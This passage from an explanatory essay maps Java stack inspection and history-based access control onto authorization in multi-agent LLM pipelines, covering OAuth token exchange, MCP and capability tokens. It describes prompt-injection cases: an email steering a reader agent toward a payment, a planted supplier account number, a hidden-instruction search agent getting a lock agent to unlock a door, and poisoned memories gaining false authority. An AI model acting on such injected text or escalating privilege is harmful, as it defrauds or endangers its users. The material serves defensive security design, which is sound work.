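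Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a program breaks at some definite point in a single run. A rule about information flow is not a safety property, because whether a secret influenced an output depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. A monitor observes only the actual run, so it can prevent the flow only by enforcing a stricter rule, which may also forbid harmless runs. The same limit applies to Abadi and Fournet's method, since it updates the current rights by following a single run. They call it a "pragmatic approximation to information-flow control" that tracks code execution but not data dependencies.

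### The Chinese Wall

One policy fits both meanings of history. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalized a rule that financial firms use to avoid conflicts of interest. An analyst who has inside information about one company may not advise its competitor. Suppose the firm has files on a bank and two oil companies. A new analyst may open any of them. After opening Oil Company A's file, the analyst may still open the bank's but not Oil Company B's. If the analyst had started with Oil Company B, the system would have refused access to Oil Company A's file instead. To apply the rule, the system must record which files each person has opened.

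In Deeds, the history is a record of a program's requests. Edjlali and colleagues give the example of a hospital that has one table of medical procedures with their dates and another of patients with the dates of their last visits. A program may read either table but not both, because together they could reveal who had which treatment.

Abadi and Fournet get a similar result from their record of code that has run. A program can use code from two competing companies, A and B, and each company's code may contain its private data. They define one permission for running A's code and another for running B's. The program starts with both, but the static rights of A's code include only the first. Once any of A's code runs, the program loses the permission to run B's code, and the next attempt fails. Neither company's code has to change, and no separate record is necessary. The policy must also prevent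 Grant and Accept from restoring the lost permission, or the program could then run B's code. The method works because using a company's data means running that company's code. It would not detect a program that opened both companies' files with its own trusted code.

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, showed that the Chinese Wall needs only the set of earlier accesses and not their order. The same is true of the Deeds policy for browsers, editors and shells, under which the monitor allows a request if the earlier requests and the new one all fit a single type of program. Fong then compared monitors that keep only such a set with monitors that see only the stack, and found that each can enforce a rule that the other cannot:

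- "Refuse *b* if *a* has ever run" needs the set. After *a* returns, the stack is the same as if *a* had never run.
- "Refuse *b* while *a* is running" needs the stack. Once *a* has run and returned, the set contains both events, and it does not change if *a* starts again.

Despite this result, Abadi and Fournet's method can imitate stack inspection because Accept removes the effect of earlier code, whereas Fong's monitors never remove an event from the set.

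Fong's examples also include the low-water-mark policy, which Kenneth Biba published in 1977. Every program and file has a level of trustworthiness. When a program reads a less trustworthy file, the program's level falls, and it can no longer write to files above the new level. This rule resembles Abadi and Fournet's, except that a program loses rights because of the data it reads rather than the code it runs.

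### Harmless code and the order of calls

The history-based method refuses some operations that earlier code did nothing to influence. *Beyond Stack Inspection* (Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann) gives an example with a main program that may write to any file and a helper that has no permissions. The helper prints "The program has started" and returns. The main program then opens a file for writing, using a name written in its own code. Stack inspection allows this, but the history-based method refuses it because the helper has run. Version C of the supplier payment would fail in the same way if its agents followed this rule. The reader agent returns only a count of unread messages, but the payment would still be refused because that agent has no permission to pay.

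If the main program opens the file first and calls the helper second, both steps succeed. Neither step depends on the other, so a programmer would expect either order to work. Pistoia and colleagues warn that this dependence on order makes programs unstable, because a failure may go unnoticed until the program is in use if nobody has tested the order that causes it. They say their examples represent problems found in the code of Eclipse, a programming tool, while its developers were adopting Java's stack inspection. Order also matters under the Chinese Wall, but there the firm wants the first choice to rule out the second.

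A programmer can repair the example by putting the call to the helper inside an Accept block. To use Accept this way throughout a program, the programmer must find every harmless call that comes before a sensitive operation and correctly judge that it is harmless. Putting Accept around every call that comes before a sensitive operation restores the behavior of stack inspection, including its failure to stop the plug-in.

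Grant has a similar weakness. Pistoia and colleagues describe a trusted class that stores its log file's name in a variable that any code can change. Untrusted code replaces the name with the password file's name. The trusted class then grants itself permission to write its log and overwrites the passwords. The history-based method does not prevent this, because the grant restores the permission that the untrusted code had removed. Pistoia and colleagues propose information-based access control, which checks only the code that influenced the operation.

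Bartoletti, Degano and Ferrari's *History-Based Access Control with Local Policies* (2005) limits the problem differently, by applying each policy to only part of a program. Its histories are sequences of sensitive operations, as in Deeds. In its example, a browser runs untrusted applets under a policy that forbids connecting to the web after reading the disk. The policy ends once the applet has finished and the browser has written its log entry for it. The browser may then connect, even if the applet read the disk. While a policy is in force, it applies to the whole history, so a disk read before the applet starts also stops the applet from connecting.

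Bartoletti and colleagues also developed a way to analyze a program before it runs. The analysis describes every history the program could produce, and possibly some it could not. If all of these histories obey the policies in force at the time, the program will never stop with a security error. This would prevent failures that depend on an untested order of calls, but only in programs that pass the analysis, and the analysis requires the whole program in advance.

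### Leaking a secret through the current rights

Because a loss of rights continues after a function returns, other code can detect that the function has run. Banerjee and Naumann show how a program could use this to reveal a secret yes-or-no value:

1. The program grants itself a permission *p*.
2. If the secret is "yes", it calls a function that does not have *p* among its static rights. If the secret is "no", it makes no call.
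3. It tests whether it still has *p*, and writes "yes" to a public variable if *p* is gone and "no" if it is not.

The program never copies the secret, and the function it calls can be harmless. Under stack inspection the test would give the same result in both cases, because the program gets *p* back when the function returns.

Banerjee and Naumann prevent the leak by analyzing the program before it runs. Wherever a secret determines whether a call happens, the analysis requires the called function to have every permission that the caller could enable at that point. The call then cannot reduce the current rights, so the rights reveal nothing about the secret. The drawback is that trusted code may not call less trusted functions at such points, even harmless ones.

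## What corresponds to the call stack in an agent pipeline?

The closest counterpart to the call stack is the delegation chain. An orchestrator hands a task to a sub-agent and waits for the result, much as a function waits for the function it called, and the sub-agent may hand part of the task to another agent. Few papers on agents draw this comparison explicitly, so the pairings below are mostly inferences from how Java works and from how *Bounded Agents* (2026) and others describe agents. An agent's "context" is the text its model receives at each step.

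| Java | Agent pipeline | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stack frame | One invocation of an agent, with its own context | The context holds text from earlier steps |
| Static rights | The agent's scope, meaning the tools and permissions its operator gave it | Agents may share one credential |
| Call | Delegation of a task | The request is in ordinary language |
| Return | Text added to the caller's context | The text can change what the caller does next |
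| New thread | Background task, queue entry or scheduled job | The task may run after the user and the first agent have gone |

A Java frame is labeled with the key that signed the function's code, and that code fixes what the function can do. An agent's next step depends instead on its context, and *Bounded Agents* points out that this context includes untrusted data. A label such as "reader agent" therefore identifies the model and its configuration, but not the steps the agent will take.

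Each Java frame has exactly one caller, whereas delegation among agents can branch and merge, as Surapani and colleagues point out. They use one graph to record who passed authority to whom and a separate one to record where content came from and where it can go. A stack search corresponds to a check on the first graph only. An email inbox belongs in both graphs because it needs protection and also supplies text that strangers wrote.

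*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a research system whose check closely resembles a stack search. Each agent holds a signed token that specifies its authority, and an agent that delegates signs a new token with the same authority or less. To check a request, the verifier starts at the newest token and works back to the first. It checks each token's signature, whether the token stays within the limits its parent had at the time of delegation, and whether anyone has since revoked it. If any of these checks fails, the whole chain is invalid.

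Unlike Java's search, this search never stops early at a caller that has asserted its own privilege for the operation, because *AGENTCAP* treats any request to widen authority as malformed. Hardy's compiler would have needed a second token of its own to write its statistics, because the user had no right to write STAT and a token that began with the user could not have gained that right.

### Who writes the record

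The Java runtime adds a frame at every call, whatever the program does. Java is also type-safe, so a program cannot treat a number as a memory address and use it to edit the stack. An applet therefore cannot skip or erase its own frame.

No single runtime records the chain of callers in an agent pipeline. A sub-agent's model receives text that does not reliably identify the agents that handled the task before. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, assign this job to the harness, their term for all the code that runs between calls to the model. The model cannot keep the record because it may misreport what it read or why it acted. In their design, the harness writes an entry whenever information moves, for example when an agent reads a web page, stores a memory or delegates a task. An entry for a delegation contains the task, the sources of its inputs,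 the permissions passed on and the result that came back. Each entry includes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous one, so later deletions are detectable, and the agent has no access to the stored entries.

A record inside the context would be easy to forge, since a web page can include a line that labels its text as coming from the user. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which one such planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to have the harness match each result to the tool call it had issued and ignore any label of origin inside the result.

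Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 multi-step runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault such as a forged source or a sub-agent exceeding its permissions. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7 percent of the faults. Records in the style of OpenTelemetry, a common standard for tracing software, revealed 23.3 percent and raised false alarms on 35 percent of the normal runs. The full records revealed 98.3 percent with no false alarms. Without the entries linking each piece of text to its sources, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3 to 48.3 percent. They chose faults that their records were designed to expose, so the results are better evidence of what ordinary logs omit than of how the system would perform against an attacker who looks for gaps.

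The design assumes a trustworthy harness, just as stack inspection assumes a trustworthy Java runtime. That assumption is harder to meet when agents belong to different organizations. Each organization's harness can record only its own part of the chain, and the receiver has to trust the sender's record of the rest, as in Wallach and Felten's design for calls between machines.

### Returned text can redirect the caller

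In Java, a returned value can do harm, as in Abadi and Fournet's plug-in example, but the program still follows the steps its programmer wrote.

Text returned to an agent can change that step too. A reader agent may return a false account number, as in version B of the supplier payment, or an instruction that leads the orchestrator to start a different task. The nearest equivalent in Java would be a returned value that rewrote the rest of the calling function while the frame kept its old label. The orchestrator would still appear in the delegation chain as a principal with permission to pay, although the author of an email had chosen its next step.

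Returned text also stays in the context and can affect many later steps. When the context grows too long, the harness usually compacts it by replacing older parts with a summary. The summary may keep a claim but omit where it came from, or lose an instruction from the user. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction preserved an average of 17 percent of users' constraints. They recommend keeping approvals and permissions in a separate store. A pipeline that keeps them only in the context can lose them, much as an optimizing compiler can discard a frame that the stack search needs.

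### Memory and queued tasks outlive the chain

Many agents save notes for later tasks. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can read untrusted content during one task, save a condensed version, and act on it during another. The saved version may omit the source and the malicious wording but keep the part that triggers the action. Stack inspection would not catch this because the first task's stack no longer exists. History-based access control would not catch it either, because in Abadi and Fournet's design the current rights belong to a thread, so a new task would not inherit the loss of rights.

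Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how often the source disappears. They wrote 350 pairs of histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated something, such as living in Seattle. In the other, the same statement came from a source without the authority to establish it, such as a third-party report. Seven language models then condensed the histories into memories, each under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from widely used memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, some unauthorized statements became memories that implied more authority than their source had. The remaining combination avoided the problem only by saving none of the statements.

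Across all combinations, an average of 17.8 percent of the unauthorized statements gained authority in this way. The models saved only 26 percent of the unauthorized statements, so about two thirds of the saved statements had gained authority.

Zhan and colleagues then gave agents memories with no record of their source, along with a task that needed the information. The agents took the unauthorized action in 50.3 percent of cases on average. In a separate test that ran from the original history to the tool call, storing a label with each memory to show what it could authorize reduced unauthorized actions from 16.9 percent to zero. The success rate on legitimate tasks barely changed, from 39.7 to 40.0 percent.

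*MemLineage* (2026) uses signatures for a similar purpose. The program that runs the agent holds a key for each principal allowed to write to memory, including the user and the agent itself, and signs each entry with the writer's key. Such work is still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with persistent state and found that only 72 dealt with authority, fewer than dealt with any other aspect it examined.

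Queued work causes a different problem because it can continue after the process that created it exits. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a task that queues a message and makes a reservation with an outside service. The user cancels the task, the controlling software revokes its token, and the original process exits. A worker on another machine can still take the message from the queue and complete the reservation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of a similar case in which sub-agents keep running after the agent that launched them is shut down.

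Java's rule for new threads covers part of this. A queue entry could carry a snapshot of the chain that created it, as a thread carries its parent's. The snapshot would show whether the task was permitted when it was created, but not whether someone has withdrawn permission since. Zhu and Wang therefore retire the original authority and place a barrier at each service that could still act on it. In their small simulated test, the late action still went through when they only cancelled the task or only retired the authority, but was blocked when they retired the authority and placed the barriers.

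They also consider a worker that serves two users. If one user withdraws permission, stopping the worker would interrupt the other user's legitimate task. If the worker continues, it may complete the first user's work under the second user's authority. Their system records which combinations of grants would justify each piece of work and which one is in use. A stack can't record this because each frame has a single caller.

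Scheduled jobs may start with no user present. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the owner sign a standing delegation that names the agent, its maximum scope, its schedule and an expiry date. The system derives a short-lived delegation from it for each run. The standing delegation takes the place of the oldest stack frame.

### OAuth tokens and their history of actors

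Most online services use OAuth, a family of standards that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. An authorization server issues the program an access token, and the program presents the token with each request. The token can identify the user and contain a "scope", a list of permitted kinds of access.

A service that receives a token often has to call another service to finish the job. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, 2020) specifies how the first service can trade its token for a new one. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so the next service cannot distinguish the first service from the user. Under delegation, the new token also identifies the first service as an "actor" working for the user. The authorization server decides which kind of token to issue.

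The actor appears in a field named `act`. If there were earlier actors, each appears inside the field of the one after it. Suppose the reader agent has followed an instruction in an email and asked the payment agent to pay, as in version A of the supplier payment. If the authorization server recorded every step, the payment agent's token would contain something like this:

```
"sub": "user",
"scope": "pay",
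"act": {
  "sub": "payment agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "reader agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

This looks like a call stack with the newest frame on the outside, but the standard forbids a service from searching it. A service may base its decision only on the current actor and the token's main fields, such as the user and the scope. Earlier actors are "informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions". The payment service can therefore check the user and the payment agent, who both have permission to pay, but it may not refuse because the reader agent lacks that permission. At most, it can require that both the user and the payment agent have permission, the rule Hardy considered for the user and the compiler at Tymshare.

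The restriction rules out the lazy form of stack inspection but not the eager one. When the payment agent exchanges the token it received from the reader agent, the authorization server could limit the new token to permissions found in both the old token's scope and the payment agent's static rights. The reader agent's token would allow only reading mail, so the new token would not allow a payment. The server needs only the old token's scope and the identity of the agent making the exchange to calculate this, not the names of earlier actors. However, the standard only mentions that a new token might have a narrower scope. Each authorization server's policy determines whether the scope is narrowed, and a server that adds a permission during an exchange has in effect made a grant.

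The history is also less dependable than a stack. Jones lets each deployment decide whether and how to sign tokens, so earlier actors may not have signed anything to confirm their part. Exchanging a token does not link the new token to the old one, and revoking the old one does not necessarily cancel the new one. Some systems drop the history altogether. DataRobot's *Delegation chains, the confused deputy, and the protocols you actually deploy* points out that the tool then authorizes the request against the agent's own permissions, which are broader than the task needs.

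Two drafts, neither adopted as a standard, aim to make these records more consistent. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) argues that the existing standard lacks common rules for preserving and validating a chain across several exchanges, and defines six ways to do it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a uniform way to represent actors in different kinds of token.

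### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent's software contains an MCP client, which sends requests to the MCP servers that provide the tools. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 28, 2026 revision, bases its rules on OAuth. Authorization is optional, and the rules apply to HTTP connections. A server that runs on the user's machine and exchanges data directly with the client should instead take its credentials from its environment.

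Where the rules apply, the client has to name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other server. If the token's scope is too narrow for a request, the server can reply with the permissions the request needs. The client should then ask for a new token that covers those permissions and all the ones it requested before. The client's permissions therefore tend to grow as it works, whereas under stack inspection the current rights shrink with each call to less trusted code.

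An MCP server may need to call another service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from passing on the client's token and requires it to use a separate token from the other service's authorization server. This prevents a token meant for one service from working at another. But the rules do not specify how the second token should record the agent or user behind the first, and they do not build on the token exchange standard. Unless developers add such a record, the call chain available to the second service begins at the MCP server.

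The July revision also removed sessions, which had linked a client's successive requests to a server. Each request now has to make sense on its own. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that some systems had relied on the session to track who was calling and on whose behalf, and that this information must now travel with each request or come from a lookup. For other data that must persist between calls, Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a tool return an identifier, which the model then passes to the next tool. This suits a shopping basket or an open document, but it would be a poor way to carry a delegation chain, because a model under an attacker's influence could omit the identifier or substitute another.

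The protocol's maintainers acknowledge in their roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026), updated on November 16, that authorization "assumes a person with a browser" who can give consent, while callers are increasingly agents that act for an absent user or start sub-agents that should have less authority than their parent. Their plans include token exchange and a standard way for agents to identify themselves. The next revision is due on March 30, 2027, but the roadmap does not commit to including these features.

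### Four frameworks and four threats

*Delegation Without Trust*, which Dantuluri and Sundi completed at the end of August 2026, compares MCP with three packages for building agents: LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. It assumes that an attacker fully controls what the model writes, and considers four threats:

- injected text leads an agent to misuse authority it legitimately holds;
- an attacker steals a token and uses it elsewhere;
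- injected text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions beyond its task;
- an attacker takes over a sub-agent that has more authority than it needs.

Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and judged MCP from its specification. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen prevented none of the four threats. MCP partly protected against stolen tokens, because each token works at only one server, but did not protect against the other three.

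They also derived eight requirements for a secure system. The three packages met none of them by default. The ratings for MCP are below, with both ratings shown where the paper's tables disagree.

| Requirement | MCP |
|---|---|
| Trace authority at every step to a person's grant | Partial |
| Narrow authority at each delegation | No |
| Tie each credential to the program it was issued to | Partial |
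| Issue short-lived credentials | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | Partial / no |
| Make revocation take effect promptly | Partial / no |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident log | No / partial |
| Make decisions outside the model | Partial |

The "yes" is generous, since MCP's rules recommend short-lived tokens but do not require them. The three packages leave authorization to the developer, which is not evidence of a defect, since none of them is presented as an authorization system. Mellafe Zuvic reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph in the audit of argument checks.

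Deployments may fall short of the specification. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 MCP servers reachable over the internet. More than 40 percent offered tools without authentication, and all 119 servers that the researchers tested for OAuth implementation flaws had at least one.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that stands between agents and tools. It issues a narrower, short-lived token at each delegation and checks every tool call. In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible next to a model's response time.

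The contrast follows largely from the setup, because one system gave the sub-agent only its task and the other gave it everything. The experiment used no real model, and both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind. The experiment does show that the narrowing that MCP lacks takes little code and almost no time. Narrowing limits a compromised agent to the actions delegated to it, but an agent with a token to pay any account could still pay the attacker's.

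## Does checking every agent in the delegation chain prevent misuse of tools?

Requiring every principal in the delegation chain to have permission for a tool call prevents an agent without that permission from getting a more privileged agent to make the call for it. The check doesn't prevent misuse when an agent returns false information and finishes, because that agent is no longer in the chain when another agent acts on the information.

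The rule is stack inspection without grants. Suppose the user has the static rights *S*₀, the agents after the user have *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on, and the acting agent has *S*ₙ. The acting agent may then use only the permissions in

*S*₀ ∩ *S*₁ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₙ.

A limited search found no paper that explicitly applies stack inspection to agents, but some papers propose a similar rule. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), each agent can pass on only capabilities it has, so the last agent "cannot exercise authority outside the intersection of the chain". In the paper's example, an agent asked to analyze a document tries to write to the user's mailbox. The write fails even if an attacker fully controls the agent, because the agent was given access only to the document.

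For the supplier payment, the rule gives these results:

| Version | Chain when the payment agent calls the tool | Rights shared by the whole chain | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | User, orchestrator, reader, payment agent | None | Refused |
| B | User, orchestrator, payment agent | Read supplier register, pay | Allowed |
| C | User, orchestrator, payment agent | Read supplier register, pay | Allowed |

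In version A, the reader may only read mail and the payment agent may not read mail, so the two have no rights in common. The check therefore refuses the request, whether or not any model recognizes the email as an attack. In version B, the reader has already returned the false account number and left the chain. Versions B and C have identical chains, so no rule based only on the chain can refuse the fraudulent payment in B and allow the genuine one in C.

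The rule also affects how a company can divide permissions. If the company wanted the reader to send routine bills directly to the payment agent, it would have to give the reader permission to pay, and version A would then succeed. The orchestrator needs permission to pay even though it never calls the payment tool. In general, an agent that delegates to many specialists needs all of their permissions and also receives all of their results.

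### A request passed down the chain

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack that resembles version A in AIOS-AutoGen, a system in which agents broadcast messages to one another. A user installs a web browser application that includes a search agent from an unknown developer. The agent has hidden instructions to get the front door unlocked before every search, but it has no access to the smart lock. When the user searches for something, the search agent broadcasts a request for help with the door, and a trusted agent that controls the lock unlocks the door.

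Ji and colleagues found that an honest search agent could make the same request after reading an injected instruction in its search results. They also built working attacks on the standard version of AutoGen and on AIOS-MetaGPT, in which agents send messages directly to each other.

This attack travels down the chain, from the search agent to the lock agent. Intersecting their scopes would stop it, because the search agent has no permission to unlock doors. But this works only if the harness records the broadcast as a delegation from the search agent. If it recorded the user as the sender, every principal in the chain might have permission.

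Ji and colleagues' own defense, SEAgent, uses labels instead of intersecting scopes. Each agent is labeled as trusted or unverified, and each tool is labeled by how sensitive it is. While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for every message, tool call and result. One policy blocks a tool of moderate or high sensitivity if any path leads to it from an unverified agent, however many agents are in between. In the door example, the path runs from the unverified browser agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool, so SEAgent blocks the call.

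Checking labels can produce a different result from checking scopes. In version A, the company built the reader agent itself and would probably label it as trusted, so this policy would not apply, even though the reader has no permission to pay. SEAgent has a separate policy for text from outside sources, which could block the payment. That policy uses the arrows for returned results, so it depends on more than the delegation chain.

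The evidence for SEAgent's multi-agent defense is one worked example, with no measured success rate. SEAgent reduced successful attacks to zero on two benchmarks, but both use single agents. On one of them, AgentDojo, 39.14 percent of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues also ran travel and mortgage tasks with several agents to measure task success and cost. They did not enforce the policies in those runs, so the results can't show how often SEAgent would block legitimate cooperation between agents.

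### A leak passed back up the chain

Information can also leak through a result without an attacker. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (October 2026) tested this in *EAIR*. An employee asks an assistant agent an ordinary planning question, for example about a project's budget. The assistant can search only a public directory, so it passes the question to a specialist agent for HR, finance or security. The specialist can read the full record, including fields the employee may not see. The assistant then relays the specialist's answer to the employee. The question never asks for private data, and the experiment includes no prompt injection.

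Ma and colleagues tested ten models in three domains, with three runs of each combination. They deliberately chose conditions in which a leak was likely:

- The request to the specialist did not include the employee's identity or permissions.
- The specialist's instructions told it to trust the assistant and give complete answers.
- The tool returned the whole record, and the restricted fields were relevant to the question.

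Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of the 90 runs (77.8 percent). Depending on the model, it leaked in anywhere from one to all nine of nine runs. Specialists disclosed restricted information in 73 runs, and the assistant passed it on in 70 of them, so a second agent in the chain provided almost no protection.

The specialists withheld some fields. Salary information never reached the employee in the 30 HR runs, but performance ratings did in 21 of them. The models seem to have judged how sensitive each field was without finding out what this employee was allowed to see.

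A filter on the final answer would have missed many of the leaks. Ma and colleagues planted unique markers in the restricted fields, but searching for exact matches found only 32 of the 70 leaks because the models often paraphrased. The researchers identified the rest with an LLM judge that had to support its decisions with quotations.

The specialists also had a tool for questioning the agent that had delegated the task, whose reply would have included the employee's identity and permissions. They used it in six runs, always after reading the record, and asked only business questions, such as which fiscal year applied. The tool's description did not mention permissions, so this is weak evidence about what the models would do with an explicit permission check.

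Ma and colleagues then changed the handoff so that trusted software attached the employee's identity, the record in question and a list of the fields this employee could see. Before the specialist ran, the software rejected any handoff that lacked this information. In 20 new runs, no restricted information reached the employee, and all 20 answers passed a simple keyword test for relevance. In one run, the software rejected three incomplete handoffs, including attempts to put the identity and permissions in the text of the question. The assistant then used the public directory to answer that the budget allocation was still pending.

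The fall from 77.8 percent to zero does not isolate the effect of passing on identity, because the new runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not one of the original ten models, and the repair also added an instruction for the specialist to return only permitted fields. With only 20 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the leak rate extends to 16.1 percent.

The repair also did not intersect the scopes. The specialist could still retrieve the whole record, and the system relied on it to leave out the restricted fields. A chain check at the database would have withheld those fields from the specialist, so it could not have disclosed them. EAIR includes an optional control of this kind, which refuses read requests without a trusted identity, but the 90 original runs had it turned off.

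A chain check could prevent the leak, even though the leak travels up the chain, because the employee is still waiting when the specialist reads the record. In version B, the reader does only what it has permission to do, and it has finished before the payment happens.

Such a check would need scopes that describe data as well as tools. The assistant's only tool is the directory search, so if its scope listed only tools, the intersection would also stop the specialist from reading fields that the employee is allowed to see.

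### Checking only what the acting agent holds

With capabilities, Hardy's preferred solution, each agent passes on only the authority the next agent needs for its part of the task. The service checks the authority that the acting agent presents and does not need to examine the chain.

Macaroons are tokens that can carry restrictions, called caveats, on how, where, when and by whom they are used. Surapani and colleagues describe how an orchestrator can narrow a token before giving it to a sub-agent, by setting a time limit, capping the number of uses or naming the recipient. A token for one supplier payment might allow a single transfer of up to 500 euros before the end of the day. The restrictions work only if the service that receives the token can interpret them.

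*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) gives a proof that delegation of this kind cannot increase authority. Each step may remove capabilities or add conditions, but nothing else. The second agent's authority is therefore within the first's, the third's is within the second's, and so on down the chain. The proof assumes that:

- each token lists the actual capabilities, since a scope name such as "finance" could mean different things to different services;
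- the service that enforces the token can evaluate its conditions;
- agents that share a limit draw on it through one account, so that two agents with a joint budget of 500 euros cannot each spend 500.

The paper describes the lack of a shared vocabulary for capabilities as a bigger obstacle than the cryptography. This matters most when agents cross company boundaries, where no single organization controls the whole system, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes.

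The October 2026 book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "authority stack" for a set of permissions belonging to one agent, not a list of callers. The stack has a layer for the agent's identity and, above it, four layers of rights: which data the agent may access, what it may infer about people, which tools it may use, and what kinds of action it may take. At every handoff, each layer of the receiving agent's stack must be within the same layer of the sender's. When an agent tries to act, the service checks only that agent's permissions, "not the requester's, not the chain's".

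Their example is a system that handles complaints to an Indian revenue office. A citizen's attachment contains an instruction to refund 5,000 rupees, and the instruction reaches a department agent in a summary. The department agent asks a second agent to make the refund and requests the necessary rights. But the department agent has no right to make payments, so the handoff gives the second agent only the right to update the complaint's status. The refund fails, as the payment does in version A.

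Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a calculation based on assumed numbers. If each handoff has an 8 percent chance of requesting more authority than the sender has, then after eight handoffs with no checks, 48.7 percent of tasks would end with an action outside the original authority. Checks that caught 95 percent of excessive requests at each handoff would reduce this to 3.16 percent, and a check at the tool that caught 90 percent of the remainder would reduce it to 0.32 percent. The calculation assumes that errors at different handoffs are independent, which would not hold if one attacker controlled the text that every agent reads.

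The capability check and the chain check are more alike than that quotation suggests. If the first token contains only rights the user has, and each handoff keeps only rights that both the sender and the receiver are allowed, then everyone in the chain is allowed every right in the last token. Checking that token has the same effect as searching the chain, just as the eager form of stack inspection gives the same answers as the lazy form. The token can contain fewer rights than everyone in the chain shares, because a sender may pass on less than it has.

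### Where the two checks disagree

In the table below, the chain check allows an action only if every principal in the chain has a static right to perform it. The token check requires that the authority for the action was passed along with the task. This assumes that the payment agent has no payment credential of its own.

| Situation | Chain check | Token check |
|---|---|---|
| Version A: the reader asks the payment agent to pay | Refuse | Refuse |
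| The user wants only a mail summary, but the reader's summary leads the orchestrator to order a payment | Allow | Refuse |
| An orchestrator without permission to pay carries the user's payment token to the payment agent | Refuse | Allow |
| Version B: the orchestrator uses a planted account number | Allow | Allow |
| Version C: the orchestrator uses the supplier register | Allow | Allow |

The assumption about credentials is essential. If the payment agent can always pay with its own credential, checking what it holds amounts to checking only the immediate caller, and version A succeeds.

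In the second row, the user, the orchestrator and the payment agent all have permission to pay, so the chain check allows a payment that the user never requested. A token issued for reading mail would not allow that payment. Something other than the orchestrator's model has to narrow the token before the orchestrator reads the summary, because an orchestrator with all the user's authority could issue a payment token. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes CapScope, a system that works this way. It uses trusted input to set an upper limit on authority for the whole task, assigns capabilities to each agent outside the model's context, and checks each tool call against the capabilities of the agent that made it.

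In the third row, a caveat lets only the payment agent use the token. The orchestrator can deliver the token without being able to pay, so it does not need every specialist's permissions. The chain check refuses the payment because the orchestrator itself lacks the right to pay, even though it only delivers the token. The authority stack would not permit this arrangement either, because it lets an agent pass on only the rights it has.

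An agent that handles two requests at once can also use a token from one to carry out the other. Suppose the orchestrator gives the payment agent a general token to pay a supplier, and the reader then asks the agent to pay someone else. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) notes that possession-based systems let the holder use a token's privileges without requiring that the use follow from the request for which the holder received the token. The payment agent could then use the orchestrator's token to carry out the reader's request, much as Hardy's compiler used its license to write the user's file. A token that names one account would prevent this. A chain check would prevent it only if the harness could determine which request led to the payment, which is difficult when both requests are in the same model's context.

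Authority may also need to change after delegation. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use. Narrowing a token limits what the agent receives, but a token already issued does not change if an earlier agent is later found to be compromised. A service that checks only the last token would still accept it.

A capability system can handle this by checking the whole chain for revoked tokens, as *AGENTCAP* does. *AGENTCAP* also has explicit rules for which types of agent may delegate to which others, and how long a chain may be. A company could leave out any rule that lets readers delegate to payment agents, which would stop version A even if the reader had permission to pay. Surapani and colleagues find that early proposals tend to combine the two approaches by recording the chain and narrowing authority at each step, but they describe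 this as an intuition shared by a few sources, not a consensus.

### The planted account number

Neither check stops version B. The user asked for a payment, the orchestrator may order it, and the payment agent may make it.

Restricting the token to one account does not help if the account number comes from the same false information. The orchestrator would receive the attacker's account number from the reader agent and issue a token valid only for that account. Every later check would pass because the payment agent would be paying the account named in its token.

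*Overlaying Governance* (2026) gives a software example that shows a similar limit. Alice asks a planning agent for help, and it asks another agent to read a design document. If the task also requires a code change, the planning agent separately delegates access to the code repository to a third agent. The system checks that each agent's authority traces back to a person with the right permissions. A malicious document therefore can't cause a code change by itself when nobody has delegated access to the repository. But if the task requires a code change, that delegation exists, and the document could influence what the coding agent writes.

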